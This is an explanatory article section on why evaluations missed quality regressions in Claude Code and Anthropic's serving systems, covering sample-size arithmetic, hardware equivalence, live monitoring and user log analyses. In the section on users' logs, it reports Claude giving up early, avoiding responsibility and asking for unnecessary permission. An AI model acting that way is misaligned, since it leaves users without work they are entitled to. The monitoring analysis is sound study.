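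The tests in 2026 were too narrow to trigger the deletion of reasoning, because a typical test runs a task from start to finish without an hour's break. An engineer could have found this fault by resuming an idle session, sending several messages and checking the stored history after each one. This test requires no statistics, and neither does a test with the 201-feature file in Cloudflare's case.

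Anthropic's staff often used versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one. Even when they tested the public version, an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the fault in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation in 2025. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Some monitoring can work within these limits. A program can count unexpected Thai characters without showing anyone the text, and engineers can send their own test questions through the live service. Routing is even easier to monitor, because counting short requests on long-input servers would not require access to the conversations.

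### How many questions reveal a three-point fall

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference in accuracy. For a difference d, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/d²,

where v is the variance, from question to question, of the difference between the two versions' scores. For a three-point fall, d is 0.03, and n is about 8,700 times v.

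The variance depends on how testers make the comparison. If accuracy falls from 80% to 77% and each version gets different questions, some of the difference comes from one set being easier. Giving both versions the same questions removes that source of noise. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) found that about 10% of answers typically change between right and wrong when engineers optimise a model, which gives a variance of about 0.10.

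| Comparison | v | Questions for a three-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each version | 0.34 | 2,940 |
| Same questions, 10% of answers change between right and wrong | 0.10 | 870 |
| Miller's example, without randomness in the answers | 0.11 | 969 |
| Miller's example, one random answer per question | 0.44 | 3,880 |
| Miller's example, ten random answers per question | 0.14 | 1,260 |

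In the second row, about 87 of the 870 answers change. With a three-point fall, about 57 go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. Testers can ignore the questions that both versions get right or both get wrong, because these don't show which version is better.

HumanEval, a common programming test, has only 164 questions. Even if both versions answer the same questions and the variance is 0.10, the test can reliably detect only falls of about seven points or more. Related questions provide less evidence than the formula assumes. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the simple estimate, so testers would need about nine times as many questions to reach the precision that the simple estimate implied.

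Faults that affect only part of the traffic are much harder to detect from average accuracy. Suppose 0.8% of requests reach the wrong servers, and accuracy on those requests falls by three points. Average accuracy falls by 0.024 points, and detecting that drop takes about 14 million questions, even at a variance of 0.10. If engineers instead send the same short questions directly to both the correct and the wrong servers, they need only about 870 questions.

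### Equivalence, live tests and gradual rollout

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware (Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs) and aims for the same quality on each. It says its equivalence standards are strict but doesn't publish them.

Requiring identical text across hardware and batch sizes would be too strict. These can change the order in which numbers are added, and the rounding that can invalidate a formal proof also makes the result depend on that order. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. On a small set of competition problems, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across the combinations was 9.15 percentage points in bf16, a 16-bit format, and zero at 32 bits. On a set of 500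 problems, the same model's standard deviation in bf16 was only about one point. Rounding can therefore change many individual answers without lowering overall accuracy much.

A better requirement limits the difference in quality. For example, it could require accuracy on every combination of model, chip and server configuration to be within one percentage point of a reference version, with 90% confidence. If the two versions are equally good but about 10% of answers change, engineers need around 8,600 questions for an 80% chance of meeting this requirement. A small test that finds no significant difference is not enough, because it may be too small to detect one.

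The questions also have to resemble actual use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that storing a model's weights in 3 bits instead of 16 lowered its rating on a seven-point scale by 0.5 points for English prose and 1.1 points for multi-step mathematics. Kaplan also checked the test itself by including a version that should have been as good as the original and others known to be worse. The check with the supposedly equal version exposed two errors in his own software. Anthropic could similarly run its evaluations on a server with the old compiler fault restored, to confirm that they detect it.

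Tests before release can't catch a later routing change, so a company also has to test the live service. If it tested 50 groups of servers daily, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each test, it would get two or three false alarms a day. Reducing the rate to one in 10,000 would cut this to about one every 200 days, but each group would have to answer about 2,300 questions a day for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall. The company should send some questions through the normal routing and others directly to each group, because either method alone could miss a fault.

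In September 2025, Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems. Those tests might not have caught the 2026 faults, which arose in Claude Code rather than in the servers. The requirement therefore has to cover the whole product, including its default settings and standing instructions.

In 2025, Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first, but this didn't catch the server faults. A gradual rollout helps only if engineers can measure a difference between the groups. The two groups send different requests, so the first row of the table applies, and engineers need about 2,940 tasks from each group to detect a three-point fall. They also need a way to measure success without violating privacy, such as checking whether a program passes its tests. The trial has to last long enough to include people who leave sessions idle and return. In April 2026, Anthropic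 promised longer trial periods, broader evaluations and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce quality.

### The users' logs and Anthropic's account

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD. Claude Code stores session records on the user's computer, and she analysed 6,852 of them, containing 234,760 actions. She concluded that Claude had become unreliable for complex engineering in about February. Her team used a script to flag moments when Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. According to TechRadar, these rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. Claw Times, citing The Register, reported that the number of times Claude read code before an edit had also fallen from 6.6 to two.

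Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that a new display setting kept Claude's reasoning out of the stored records, which probably distorted her analysis. This is a good objection to her estimates of how much Claude reasoned, but not to her count of how often it read code. Her data have other weaknesses. They come from one team, whose work may have changed, and the count of flagged moments would start at zero if the team had only just installed the script.

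Anthropic's account doesn't fully explain her findings either. Its first listed change came on 4 March, but Laurenzo dated the decline to February. Cherny mentioned another change, on 9 February, that let the model adjust how long it reasoned. *The Claude Code Nerf* says he later conceded that this sometimes left Claude with no reasoning at all on a turn. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't list that change as a cause. Laurenzo also said that her team had used maximum effort for some time without improvement. If the team was already using it in early March, the lower default can't explain the problems that began then. The deletion of reasoning started more than two weeks too late to have caused them.

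Other outside figures are harder to use. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but the report doesn't explain how they calculated it. Nolan also cites tests in which Opus 4.7 introduced security weaknesses in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for an older Claude model. These tests compare two models, and *evalci* (2026) warns that even a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often noise.

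Many users were angriest about Anthropic's first response. Nolan reports that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit". InfoQ reports one user's claim that the instruction to be brief was still in place after Anthropic said it had removed it.

Outsiders can check some of these claims. Session records can show a change in behaviour, and users may be able to inspect the instructions that Claude Code sends. Regular tests can also detect changes in a provider's service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes, found by testing 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. But *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that tests of a model's text can't prove which component changed, or whether someone changed it on purpose. Only Anthropic, or an auditor with access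 to its internal records, can confirm what shares of traffic were misrouted, whether the models' weights stayed the same, and whether a shortage of computing power influenced Anthropic's decisions.
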